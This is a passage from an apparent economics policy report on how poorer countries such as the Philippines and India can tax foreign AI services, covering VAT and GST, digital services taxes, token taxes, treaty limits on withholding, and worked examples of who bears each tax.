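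Anthropic may still earn rent despite the loss. Matching donations is not a cost of supplying Claude, and without those charges the company would have made an operating profit of about 8 percent of revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an adjusted margin of 15 percent, which also excludes pay in shares. At that margin, Anthropic would earn $1.5 million on the retailer's contract, although share pay is a real cost to the company's owners. Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

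Sacra warns that Anthropic's computing bill covers more than serving customers, so the company may earn a large surplus on each answer Claude gives and spend it on training the next model. Much of that surplus would be a quasi-rent, like the $5,000 a month that the invented AI company needed to repay its training costs. Without a breakdown of the computing bill, a tax authority in Manila could not tell how much of the surplus was rent.

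Investors expect Anthropic to make large profits later. In May 2026 they bought shares at a price that valued the company at $965 billion. Earlier shareholders have already gained from those expected profits, and a country that only buys Claude has no claim on their gains.

Nvidia's profit looks more like rent, although not all of it is. If its shareholders had $400 billion tied up in the business and needed a return of 10 percent a year, the normal return would be $10 billion a quarter, leaving $55 billion of the quarterly profit. Some of this rewards risky earlier research, and some may disappear when rivals produce more chips, but a large sum would remain even after a generous allowance for both.

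Cloud companies sit between the chip designer and the AI company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Google also designs its own AI chips, so it can profit from Claude as a chip designer, cloud provider, reseller and shareholder. Rijo notes that Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

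The Philippine retailer has no contract with most of these companies. Its money may pass from the AI company to a cloud company and then to Nvidia, which earns the largest profit in the chain, all outside the Philippines. The Philippines can tax what the retailer pays, but it has no legal basis for taxing Nvidia's profit on a chip that another company installs in Virginia. Taxing the retailer's payment might not reduce that profit either, because the AI company still needs the chips to serve its other customers.

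### Competition and downloadable models

Lower prices can also pass rent to people in poorer countries without any tax. The invented AI company from earlier charged $20 a month for a service that cost it $12 to supply, and had 1,000 subscribers. Suppose they all live in the Philippines and a rival offers an equally good service for $14. If the company matches that price, its subscribers together save $6,000 a month, and its surplus over running costs falls from $8,000 to $2,000. A 25 percent tax on the original $8,000 would have raised $2,000. The Philippines as a whole is better off with the competition than with the tax, although the money goes to subscribers instead of the treasury.

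The accounts contain some evidence of this. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. That is about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue. Sacra also describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI, and customers who move work between the two companies whenever a new model does it better.

Models with downloadable weights add to the pressure. When a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, any company with enough computers can run it and sell access. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Sacra notes that US hosting companies such as Fireworks now sell access to it. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, but that matters little to a shop that wants AI to answer questions about deliveries.

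A hosting company doesn't have to recover the cost of training. In the invented example, the original developer needs $12 per subscriber for running costs and another $5 to repay its training costs, so it can't charge less than $17 for long. A host with the same running costs could charge $12.50 and make a profit. The developer can then charge $17 or more only to customers who will pay for a model that is a few months ahead. This competition limits rent, but it may also leave the developer unable to cover its training costs, in which case it may stop publishing its weights. Models that people have already downloaded would remain available, including to companies that want to run them in their own country.

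Customers with demanding work still pay a premium. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at five times the price of its smaller Sonnet 5.5 for the same amount of text. Competition between models does little to reduce the rent earned on chips, since a company that hosts Kimi K3 needs chips as much as Anthropic does. Cheap models may increase demand for chips by making more uses worthwhile.

Lower AI prices can reduce a finance ministry's revenue. If competition cuts the retailer's bill from $10 million to $5 million for the same service, a tax on the payment collects half as much, even though the retailer is $5 million better off. The ministry can collect part of that gain through company tax on the retailer's higher profit. It gets nothing when the Chicago bank's AI bill falls by half, and the lower price gives the bank another reason to close the call centre in Manila.

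## What does value-added tax on foreign AI services raise, and who pays it?

VAT is the easiest tax to apply to the Manila bookkeeper's subscription because the permanent-establishment rule does not restrict it. The Philippines and India both charge VAT on digital services from abroad, including AI subscriptions.

### How a state collects VAT from a seller abroad

Before a country can charge VAT on a foreign AI service, its law must treat the service as supplied there. Some VAT laws treat a service as supplied where the seller performs it. Under such a rule, an answer computed in Virginia for a customer in Manila would be supplied in the United States, and Philippine VAT would not apply. Hebous and colleagues recommend using the customer's location in most cases, because it is usually the best available sign of where people consume the service. The seller then needs evidence of that location.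 Anthropic uses the billing address, which on most plans it takes from the customer's payment method, according to its *Understanding your billing address and tax calculation*.

When a consumer buys from a foreign seller, the seller registers with the tax authority, adds VAT to the bill, then files a return and hands over the tax, usually through a simplified online system. If the consumer buys through an app store or marketplace, the law can make the platform hand over the tax instead. Hebous and colleagues suggest this where the platform controls the payment or the main terms of the sale.

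When the customer is a business, most countries use a "reverse charge", which means the buyer calculates and reports the VAT on its own purchase. A business that can claim full credit gets the same amount back, so some countries don't require the reverse charge from such buyers. The reverse charge matters more for banks, schools and public bodies, which often can't claim VAT back. Without it, they could avoid the tax by buying from abroad, and local suppliers would lose sales.

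### The Philippine tax

President Marcos signed Republic Act 12023 on 2 October 2024. According to the Department of Finance's *Recto*, it applies the ordinary 12 percent VAT to all digital services consumed in the Philippines, whereas previously only local providers had to charge it. The tax took effect on 2 June 2025. The law defines a digital service as one supplied over a network where the supply is "essentially automated", according to KPMG's *RR 03-2025 clarifications or more questions* (2025). An AI model that answers requests easily fits this definition.

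Foreign sellers with annual sales above ₱3 million, or about $50,000, must register for VAT in the Philippines. Exemptions include online courses and financial services, and 5 percent of the revenue goes to the country's creative industry, according to VATupdate's *Philippines imposes 12% VAT on non-resident digital service providers* (2024). EY's *Philippines issues implementing rules for VAT on Digital Services Law* says the government can block the services of a seller that fails to register. Under the rule given in PwC's *Tax Alert No. 12*, appointing a local agent to handle the VAT does not turn a foreign seller into a company doing business in the Philippines, so compliance carries little risk for the seller's profits.

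Confusion over the payment currency caused significant delays early on. A Deloitte tax specialist quoted in Manila Bulletin's *BIR collects ₱2.8 billion from new digital service VAT levy* (2025) said foreign sellers had expected to pay in pesos, as the law required, but discovered at the deadline that they had to pay in dollars.

Collections have nevertheless beaten the forecasts. The government planned on ₱3.6 billion for 2025, according to the Department of Budget and Management's *List of Priority Tax Reform Measures*, but the tax brought in about ₱8 billion, according to Manila Bulletin's *BIR eyes ₱20 billion digital tax windfall to fuel 2026 collection goals* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it brought in ₱17.5 billion (about $290 million). Xinhua's *Philippine digital service tax collections hit 307 mln USD in H1* (2026) compares this with ₱6.6 billion in the tax's first six months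 and reports that the head of the tax bureau credited rising digital activity. But digital activity can hardly have grown to more than two and a half times its earlier level in so short a time, so much of the increase probably came from sellers and buyers who had only just begun to comply.

At the pace of early 2026, the tax would bring in ₱35 billion a year, or about 1.1 percent of the bureau's 2025 collections. This overstates the gain to the treasury because it includes tax that businesses later claim back. Inosante's *Digital VAT collection nears P7 billion* reports that business buyers withheld ₱3.79 billion of the first ₱6.57 billion, or 58 percent, and foreign sellers paid the other ₱2.78 billion. Some of the sellers' share also came from sales to businesses. Inquirer's *PH nets nearly P3-B digital VAT from tech companies* reports collections of ₱2.79 billion by early September 2025,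 including ₱1.14 billion on sales to businesses. If this is the same money that Inosante attributes to foreign sellers, consumers accounted for only a quarter of the ₱6.57 billion.

On these shares, the state would keep about $150 million to $250 million of the roughly $580 million it now collects each year, plus the tax that banks and other exempt buyers can't claim back. Most of that comes from advertising, streaming, games, cloud storage and other services that people were buying before ChatGPT existed.

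### India's GST

India has charged GST on imported online services, legally termed "online information and database access or retrieval", since it introduced the tax on 1 July 2017. The rate is 18 percent. A foreign company has to register and pay the tax when it sells to customers who are not registered for GST, while registered businesses pay the tax on their purchases themselves under the reverse charge.

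Until October 2023, India's definition covered only services that involved minimal human intervention, and only customers who used them for purposes other than commerce or industry. India then removed both conditions, which some platforms had used to stay outside the tax, according to A2Z Taxcorp's *India eyes new GST revenue stream from burgeoning digital services market*.

India's revenue from the tax rose from ₹800 million in the year to March 2018 to ₹26.75 billion in the year to March 2024, with 574 foreign companies registered, according to Business Standard's *DGGI suggests info-sharing with foreign governments, blocking websites*. The 2024 figure was worth about $320 million at the time, or only about 0.1 percent of India's total GST, and implies taxed sales of about $1.8 billion. India's figure excludes tax that registered businesses report under the reverse charge, which the Philippine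 total includes, so comparing the two directly would make India look much less successful than it is.

India's tax investigators have also found foreign platforms that sell to Indians without registering. Taxo.online's *India eyes new GST revenue stream from burgeoning digital services market* (2025) reports that investigators have been asking large Indian businesses that deal with these platforms to share details and press the platforms to register. They have also proposed blocking websites. A state has few other ways to pressure a seller with no local staff or bank account.

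### Which AI companies charge it

OpenAI told Philippine users that it would add 12 percent VAT from 1 August 2025 unless they supplied a tax number, according to a notice quoted in Wazzup Pilipinas' *OpenAI Implements VAT in Philippines* (2025). It appears to do the same in India, where a customer wrote on OpenAI's forum that the company stopped adding 18 percent GST to credit purchases after the customer entered a GST number (*GST no longer being charged after adding GST number in India*).

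Google's Asian company was among 371 foreign providers that had registered in the Philippines by September 2025, according to Inquirer, but Google also sells advertising and many other products there besides AI. The cloud company DigitalOcean charges 12 percent tax in the Philippines and 18 percent in India. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, exclude taxes from its fees and make the customer responsible for them. Anthropic asks for a VAT number in some locations, but its help pages on VAT do not name the countries where it collects the tax.

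Letting customers remove the tax by entering a tax number creates a loophole, because Philippine employees have tax numbers even if they don't run a business. Grant Thornton's *Updates and clarifications on the implementation of VAT on digital services* lists the checks a foreign seller may use: asking for the number, putting a tick box on its website or requesting registration documents. An employee with no business could pass the first two, and then nobody would pay the VAT.

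The Indian customer on the forum did not know why the tax had disappeared, and may not have known about the reverse charge. If the customer could have claimed all the tax back as a credit, the state lost nothing from any failure to pay it. The state loses money when the buyer is a consumer or an exempt organisation.

### Tax on the two $10 million payments

If Philippine consumers together spent $10 million on foreign AI and a Philippine retailer spent the same amount, a 12 percent VAT would raise $1.2 million from each. The state would keep the consumers' $1.2 million because consumers don't file VAT returns and so can't claim it back.

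The retailer must send its $1.2 million to the tax bureau within ten days after the end of each month in which it withholds tax, and can then subtract the same amount from the VAT on its own sales. If those sales are $200 million, with $24 million of VAT, and we ignore its other purchases, the retailer would pay the state $24 million without VAT on AI. With that VAT, the retailer pays $1.2 million on the AI and $22.8 million on its sales, so the state still gets $24 million, but some of it earlier.

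Other buyers give different results:

| Who spends $10 million on foreign AI | VAT at 12% | What comes back to the buyer | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $1.2 million | Nothing | $1.2 million |
| A retailer registered for VAT | $1.2 million | $1.2 million credit | Nothing |
| A bank that can't claim VAT back | $1.2 million | $300,000 off its company tax | $900,000 |
| A call centre that exports all its work | $1.2 million | $1.2 million credit or refund | Nothing |

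The bank's result assumes that the bank deducts the VAT as a business expense, which the Philippine rules allow, and pays the ordinary 25 percent tax on profit. The call centre owes no VAT on its exports, so it may have to wait for a refund of the VAT it pays. If the refund is slow, the VAT becomes a cost to an exporter already competing with AI.

A free plan raises no VAT. If a Philippine shop pays to advertise to the plan's users, VAT applies to the advertisement, but a VAT-registered shop claims the tax back.

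Even the $1.2 million from consumers is not all additional revenue. Someone who spends ₱336 at an eatery that charges VAT pays ₱36 in tax. If that person spends the ₱336 on an untaxed foreign subscription instead, the state loses the ₱36. Charging VAT on the subscription prevents this loss but leaves total VAT the same as before the person subscribed.

### Who bears it

Published prices suggest that customers pay nearly all of the tax, at least at first. When OpenAI began charging Nigeria's 7.5 percent VAT in November 2025, the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus rose by exactly that percentage, from ₦31,500 to ₦33,862.50, according to Nairametrics' *ChatGPT users in Nigeria to pay more as OpenAI adds 7.5% VAT* (2025). OpenAI's *Taiwan VAT and eGUI* describes Taiwan's 5 percent VAT as "not an additional charge for OpenAI services". When the Philippine tax began, Netflix raised the price of its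 premium plan by slightly more than the tax, from ₱549 to ₱619, or 12.8 percent, according to NoypiGeeks. The Philippine tax bureau had said that price rises would be minimal, according to GMA News.

The running costs of AI gave the invented company a reason to raise its price, and they may explain part of OpenAI's increase too. OpenAI may also find it simpler to set one pre-tax price for many countries than to work out the most profitable price under each country's VAT. Whatever the reason, a Nigerian subscriber who keeps ChatGPT Plus pays the whole tax.

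The evidence on who pays is weaker for plans with local prices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in the Philippines at ₱300 a month including VAT, according to phtechknow's *OpenAI launching ChatGPT Go in the Philippines for only Php 300* (2025). OpenAI keeps about ₱268 of that and the state gets ₱32. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have charged ₱268 without the tax. If it would have charged ₱300 anyway, because that is a convenient price and many Filipinos would refuse to pay more, OpenAI bears the whole ₱32. Researchers can't determine this from price increases in the weeks after a new tax. Local prices may become more common as AI companies compete for customers in poorer countries.

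### The IMF's case for VAT

Hebous and colleagues estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services could bring in up to 3.4 percent of total tax revenue in emerging economies and 7.7 percent in low-income countries. For the Philippines, 3.4 percent would be about $2.4 billion a year, slightly more than the state now collects directly from outsourcing. But the estimate is an upper bound, because it assumes that sellers deliver every service digitally if they can, and it counts insurance, banking, telecommunications and various business services. A significant share of these services is domestic, so the Philippines may already tax some of them.

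The potential revenue from AI is much smaller. If the Philippines spends roughly $400 million a year on foreign AI, a 12 percent VAT would raise $48 million before any credits. That is about 2 percent of what the state collects from outsourcing, and businesses would get much of it back as credits.

The IMF paper favors VAT over narrower taxes mainly because businesses get credit for the VAT they pay, so the tax does not build up in their prices. VAT also treats foreign and local suppliers alike, so a Philippine AI company does not have to charge 12 percent more than a foreign rival with the same costs. The paper predicts that VAT would raise more than a narrow digital services tax or customs duties on downloads, with less distortion. VAT also helps poorer states because it does not depend on the supplier's profit. If consumers spend $10 million on Claude, they generate $1.2 million of VAT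 even in a quarter when Anthropic makes a loss.

They also advise against reduced rates for particular digital products. A government might want to exempt AI subscriptions to help students, but the seller could leave its price unchanged and take the tax cut as profit. Hebous and colleagues cite theoretical work on e-books in which a lower VAT mainly raises publishers' profits. If the same happened with AI subscriptions, an exemption would transfer money from the Philippine treasury to a foreign company.

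The main objection to VAT is that the foreign company keeps most of its rent. If the price rises by the full tax, Philippine residents pay the $1.2 million. The state could try to capture more of the rent by taxing foreign AI at a higher rate than other services. But much of the case for VAT rests on equal treatment, which a higher rate would abandon, and OpenAI could add the extra tax to customers' bills, as it did with VAT in Nigeria.

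## Do digital services taxes or token taxes fall on the foreign company?

Governments adopted digital services taxes (DSTs) to get money from foreign technology companies rather than from their customers. The permanent-establishment rule stopped countries such as France from taxing Google's profit on sales it made from abroad, so they taxed its revenue instead. They designed the tax to fall outside tax treaties, so no treaty partner had to agree to it. The company calculates and pays the tax but can try to recover the money by raising its prices.

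### What a DST covers

Most digital services taxes apply to a short list of services. Hebous and colleagues compared nine of them, with rates of 2 to 5 percent. All nine cover online advertising, and all but Austria's cover marketplaces and other platforms that connect buyers and sellers. In most of the nine countries, a company owes the tax only if its group earns at least €750 million a year worldwide and passes a domestic threshold, such as €25 million in France or €3 million in Spain. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft meet the French thresholds, but few French companies do, according to EconoFact's *The US*.

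Legislators wrote most of these lists before ChatGPT existed. A $20 subscription to an AI model is not an advertisement, a marketplace or a sale of user data, so the French and Spanish taxes don't appear to cover it. The British tax covers search engines. An inspector might argue that a model that searches the web is a search engine, but would have trouble arguing that a model that writes code is one. If the AI company shows advertisements to people on a free plan, most of the existing taxes cover the advertising revenue.

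Türkiye and Nepal define taxable digital services more broadly. Türkiye includes certain cloud-computing services, which might cover a business's payments for each use of an AI model. But the Tax Foundation, a US research group, reports that Türkiye's rate fell from 7.5 to 5 percent in 2026 and will fall to 2.5 percent in 2027, so the country is giving up much of the revenue. Nepal charges foreign companies 2 percent on all digital services once they sell more than about €12,000 a year there. On its face, that covers both AI subscriptions and payment per use, so Nepal's law is a better starting point than France's for a government that wants to tax AI this way.

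The law must also define where a service takes place. For advertising, tax authorities use the location of the person who sees the advertisement, even if the advertiser and the platform are both abroad. For cloud computing, they usually use the location of the paying customer, even if a business buys the service for people elsewhere to use. Under that rule, AI that a parent company in Texas buys for its Manila call centre would count as a Texan purchase. The Philippines could instead base its rule on where the staff are, but it would then depend on the AI company's records to enforce it. Neither rule would cover the Chicago bank's purchase of AI.

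A tax on large companies also leaves some competitors untaxed, since a small firm that hosts a downloadable model could stay below the thresholds. OpenAI would then find it harder to pass the tax on to customers, because they could move to the untaxed host, but the state would collect nothing from those who switched.

### India's two equalisation levies

India has the longest record of taxing foreign digital services among poorer countries. *The Taxation of the Digital Economy in Practice* (Quiñones, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the 6 percent "equalisation levy" that India introduced in 2016 on Indian businesses' payments to foreign companies for online advertising. The Indian advertiser deducted the levy from the payment, so it worked more like a withholding tax than a DST. India kept the levy out of its Income-tax Act to avoid the limits in its tax treaties, so foreign companies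 could not credit it against their income tax at home.

In 2020 India added a 2 percent levy on foreign companies that sold goods or services online to people in India. The seller paid this levy itself, every quarter. The levy applied to companies with annual sales above ₹20 million (about $235,000 at 2025 exchange rates), and exempted companies with a permanent establishment in India and payments already subject to the 6 percent levy. A marketplace owed 2 percent of the full price of whatever it sold for others, not just of its commission. On a ₹100 sale with a ₹15 commission, it owed ₹2, or 13 percent of the commission.

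Hebous and colleagues describe the 2020 levy as covering all digital services. It would probably have applied to a ChatGPT subscription sold from abroad, although companies complained that the law's definition of "e-commerce supply or services" was ambiguous.

| Year to March | Revenue from both levies | |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ₹3.4 billion | First year of the 6% levy |
| 2020 | ₹11.4 billion | Last year of the 6% levy alone |
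| 2021 | ₹20.6 billion | First year of the 2% levy |
| 2022 | ₹38.2 billion | |
| 2023 | ₹38.6 billion | |
| 2024 | ₹39.4 billion | |
| 2025 | ₹33.5 billion | The 2% levy ended on 1 August 2024 |

The revenue for the year to March 2024 was about $470 million. That was nearly 50 percent more than India collected in GST from foreign sellers of online services, but only about 0.1 percent of its central tax revenue.

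In the following year, the 2 percent levy applied for only four months, yet total revenue fell by 15 percent. So advertising probably brought in most of the money by then, though growth in advertising and the timing of payments make it hard to say how much. India also ended the 6 percent levy on 1 April 2025. Quiñones and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to feedback from businesses and a wish to align with an emerging international consensus. An opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), links the second repeal to US pressure.

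### How a tax can take a monopolist's rent

The levies raised money, but we can't tell from the revenue whether Google's shareholders or the Indian shops that advertised on Google paid it. In *Trade Warfare*, Brander and Spencer (1984) showed that a country that buys from a foreign monopoly can usually gain by taxing the imports, because the price tends to rise by less than the tax and the monopoly pays the rest out of its rent. They analysed tariffs, but a tax on a foreign seller's revenue works the same way.

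Suppose one foreign company sells AI in a country where demand is P = 100 − Q, so it sells one more unit each time it lowers the price by 1. Each unit costs 40 to supply. The company's profit is (P − 40) × Q, which is highest when it charges 70 and sells 30 units.

With a 10 percent tax on revenue, the company keeps nine-tenths of the price, so its profit is (0.9P − 40) × Q. It maximizes profit by selling 27.8 units at a price of 72.2. The tax on each unit is 7.2, of which buyers pay 2.2, or about 31 percent, through the higher price, and the company pays the other 5. The state collects 201. Buyers lose 64, nearly all of it because they pay more for what they still buy, so the country gains about 136 overall. The company loses 206, which is more than the country gains, so the tax causes a net loss worldwide, but that loss falls entirely abroad.

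The result depends on competition and on the cost of each unit:

| | Price before tax | Price after tax | What the seller keeps per unit | Buyers' share of the tax | Change for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, unit cost of 40 | 70 | 72.2 | 65 | 31% | +136 |
| Competition, unit cost of 70 | 70 | 77.8 | 70 | 100% | −30 |
| Monopoly, no unit cost | 50 | 50 | 45 | 0% | +250 |

If competing sellers charge a price that just covers their cost of 70, they cannot accept less, so buyers pay the whole tax. The country loses 30 because some people stop buying a service that was worth more to them than it cost. If the monopoly has no unit cost, a tax on its revenue is a tax on its rent, so it keeps its price the same.

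Even with a monopoly, the gain depends on how demand responds to price. In the example, customers become more sensitive as the price rises, which discourages the company from raising it much. If they were equally sensitive at every price, the company would raise its price to 77.8 and buyers would bear the whole tax, as they would under competition. Brander and Spencer found that in this case a country should not tax the imports. Nobody knows in which of these ways Filipino subscribers respond to price.

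Many supporters of DSTs had in mind something close to the case with no unit cost. *The Economics of the Digital Services Tax* (2019) argues that small countries have a reason to tax digital imports because serving another user costs almost nothing. *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent* compares the tax to a royalty on oil or minerals, since a platform earns part of its rent from users in a particular place. This reasoning fits AI less well than it fits social networks, because every answer uses computing power and an AI company's advantage comes largely from a model it trained elsewhere.

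A leading model that customers can't easily replace is closer to the monopoly with a unit cost of 40, where cost is 57 percent of the price. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but part of that spending was not for serving customers. If the unit cost were 20 instead of 40, buyers would bear 18 percent of the tax. Routine work that several cheap models can do is closer to the competitive case, where buyers would bear most of a tax that applied to every supplier.

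A free plan funded by advertising also has computing costs. Hebous and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a tax on advertising revenue does not change a platform's behaviour if its operating costs are negligible. An AI company would earn less from each free user after the tax but still spend as much on each answer, so it might offer fewer free answers.

All of these calculations assume that the tax does not change the AI model itself. *The Economics of the Digital Services Tax* predicts that the quality of digital services would fall if such taxes spread. The Philippines alone is too small a market to have that effect, so the prediction gives it little reason not to tax.

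### Evidence from existing taxes

*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from the fees Amazon charges independent sellers on its site. In most of the countries studied, Amazon raised these fees by roughly the amount of the digital services tax, and the sellers largely passed the increase on to shoppers.

In a 2025 draft, Langenmayr and Muddasani examined Amazon's fees for storing, packing and delivering goods from December 2017 to February 2022 in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, which introduced DSTs, and in Germany, which did not. They also compared the prices of identical products sold by independent sellers, whose fees bore the tax, and by Amazon itself, whose own retail sales did not. The independent sellers' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 percent more than Amazon's. Langenmayr and Muddasani found no increase for books in France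 and Spain, where the law restricts price changes on new books, which supports the view that the tax caused the increases on other products.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2025 draft estimated that fees rose on average by about half the tax, while the 2026 version reports a rise of roughly the full tax in most countries, though Amazon barely raised its fees in Italy. Storage and delivery have high costs per parcel, so they are more like AI computing than like a social network, but an AI subscription has no independent seller between the company and the customer.

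Companies' own notices suggest the same thing. Since 20 March 2026, sellers based in the United Kingdom have paid a 3 percent "digital services fee" on top of Amazon's charges for sales in its French, Italian and Spanish stores, according to Amazon's *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*. Google adds 5 percent to advertising bills in Austria, 3 percent in Spain and 2 percent in the United Kingdom, matching each country's tax rate. In France and Italy, where the tax is 3 percent, Google adds 2 percent and 2.5 percent respectively. These surcharges don't prove that advertisers bear the tax, because Google sells much of its advertising by auction and advertisers who expect a surcharge can bid less.

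In their IMF paper, Hebous and colleagues studied trade instead of prices, using data on services trade between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2023. They compared imports of digital services with imports of other services before and after a country adopted a DST, and made the same comparison for countries without one. Digital imports fell relative to imports of other services. If foreign companies had paid the whole tax out of rent and kept their prices the same, customers would have had no reason to buy less.

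They call the result suggestive. It also needs caution because their digital category is telecommunications, computer and information services, while trade statistics normally count advertising under other business services. The study therefore partly measures changes in services that most DSTs don't tax.

The same paper cites a French forecast that consumers would bear about 55 percent of the tax, businesses that use the platforms about 40 percent, and the targeted companies only about 5 percent. Deloitte made this forecast in 2019, before anyone could observe what the companies did, so it is much weaker evidence than the Amazon study.

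Nobody has yet measured who bears a digital services tax on AI. The Amazon study suggests that customers in a poorer state would probably pay much of it, particularly if the company lists the tax as a separate charge.

### What a 3 percent tax would raise

Digital services taxes raise less than 0.1 percent of total tax revenue in most countries that have them, according to Hebous and colleagues. In 2024 they raised $956 million in the United Kingdom, $891 million in France, $536 million in Italy and $442 million in Spain, according to a Bloomberg Government opinion piece. Only 18 groups paid the British tax in its first year, and five of them paid about 90 percent of it.

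On each of the two hypothetical $10 million payments for foreign AI, one by a Philippine retailer and one by consumers, a 3 percent DST would raise $300,000. The tax does not depend on profit, so it would raise this even from a supplier that made a loss. (The United Kingdom lets companies with low or negative margins reduce what they owe.) The effect on the Philippines depends on whether the supplier adds the tax to its bills, as the table shows for the simple case where nobody buys less:

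| | State gains | Local buyers lose | Country gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, supplier adds the whole tax | $225,000 | $225,000 | Nothing |
| Consumers, supplier adds the whole tax | $300,000 | $300,000 | Nothing |
| Either, supplier adds none of it | $300,000 | Nothing | $300,000 |

When the price rises, the retailer deducts the extra $300,000 and pays $75,000 less company tax. If buyers bore 31 percent, as in the monopoly example, the country would gain about $207,000 on either payment.

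Business customers cannot claim a credit or refund for a digital services tax, so a supplier that passes the tax on also raises costs for a Manila call centre that exports all its work.

If the Philippines spends $400 million a year on foreign AI, a 3 percent tax with no thresholds would raise $12 million. That is about half a percent of the $2.2 billion the state now collects directly from outsourcing. In India, with spending of about $2 billion, the same tax would raise $60 million, roughly an eighth of what the equalisation levies raised at their peak.

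### Taxes on tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that an AI model reads or writes. AI companies usually charge businesses by the number of tokens. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill to tax tokens, and Bill Gates has supported the idea, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed a charge of "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process.

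Other proposals called token taxes are taxes on revenue, which makes them digital services taxes that cover AI. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models. *Position* (2026) also proposes a percentage tax. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company that bills $1 for tokens pays 10 cents.

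A fixed charge per token is worse for the buying country than a percentage tax. In the monopoly example, the 10 percent tax came to 7.2 per unit. If the state charged a fixed 7.2 instead, the price would rise to 73.6, buyers would bear half the tax instead of 31 percent, and the country's gain would fall from 136 to 89. Under the percentage tax, the company owes more on each unit when it raises its price, so it chooses a smaller increase. A fixed charge stays the same when the price rises, and it would raise the price even if units cost nothing to supply.

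Fixed charges also fall most heavily on cheap models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as Sonnet 5.5 for the same amount of text, so a charge equal to 3 percent of Fable's price would be 15 percent of Sonnet's. A shop in Manila is more likely to be using Sonnet.

Tokens are also hard to count consistently. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, says that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on how each company's software divides up text. The same message often takes more tokens in Hindi than in English, so a fixed charge per token could tax Hindi speakers more for the same answer.

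*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that a token is an accounting unit that the company can redefine, and prefers a levy on revenue. *Position* gives this objection less weight, because companies that reduced their token counts to save tax would also save energy. It proposes auditing token use, and estimating it from average use when audits fail. A tax authority in Manila would have trouble auditing computers in Virginia, and many consumers pay by the month, so there is no price per token to tax. The authority could much more easily check sales to Philippine customers against card payments and VAT returns.

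Hebous and Klemm object to any tax aimed specifically at AI, partly because it risks inefficiency, and would rather tax rents. Some supporters of new AI taxes reply that governments can't rely on existing taxes. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax has already failed with large multinationals, so "we still need something new". Brookings' *Future tax policy* adds that AI may shrink the wages that governments now tax.

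For the Philippines, the reply is partly right. Hebous and Klemm's preferred tax on rent is better, but the permanent-establishment rule generally stops a source country from levying it. A revenue tax could capture some of the same rent if the AI company has market power and can't pass on the whole tax. Foreign shareholders would mostly bear the part it can't pass on. But the rate would have to stay low, because a high one would make local firms use less AI. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out.

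*Position* presents the token tax as a way to reduce global inequality, because countries would collect it where people use the tokens rather than where the computers are. This would give the Philippines revenue from the Manila bookkeeper's subscription. But the Chicago bank uses its tokens in Chicago, so the tax on the AI that replaced the Manila call centre would go to the United States.

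## Can a state withhold tax on AI payments or declare the supplier present?

A treaty that stops the Philippines from taxing a foreign company's business profit may still let it tax certain payments to that company. India and the Philippines require local firms to withhold income tax from royalties and many service fees they pay abroad. India's ordinary rate is 20 percent plus surcharges, and the Philippine rate is 25 percent. Treaties limit these taxes because they are income taxes.

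### Royalty, technical fee or business profit

How much a treaty allows depends on what the payment is for. A royalty pays for the use of intellectual property, such as a copyright or patent. A technical fee pays for managerial, technical or consultancy work. Most other income from selling services is business profit. The treaties that India and the Philippines have with the United States set these limits:

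| Type of payment | India–US treaty | Philippines–US treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty | Generally up to 15% | Up to 25%, or less if the Philippines has promised another country a lower rate |
| Technical fee | Generally up to 15%, but only if the service "makes available" technical knowledge | No separate rule, so normally business profit |
| Business profit | Nothing without a permanent establishment | Nothing without a permanent establishment |

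Liu, Klemm and Lal (2025) found in *Shaping Services Trade* that 78 percent of the treaties they studied bar withholding tax on technical fees, while only 15 percent bar it on royalties. A government that wants to tax AI payments therefore has a reason to classify them as royalties.

A payment for an AI subscription doesn't look much like a royalty. The Manila bookkeeper sends in two ledgers and gets an answer, but no copy of the model and no right to reproduce it. The tax authority had a stronger case in *Engineering Analysis Centre of Excellence* (2021), because the Indian companies involved had bought copies of foreign software to use or resell. India had amended its law in 2012 to treat such payments as royalties. India's Supreme Court held that the buyers had acquired a copyrighted product but no rights in the copyright. It also held that the narrower definition of royalties in the tax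 treaties overrode the amended law, so the buyers did not have to withhold tax.

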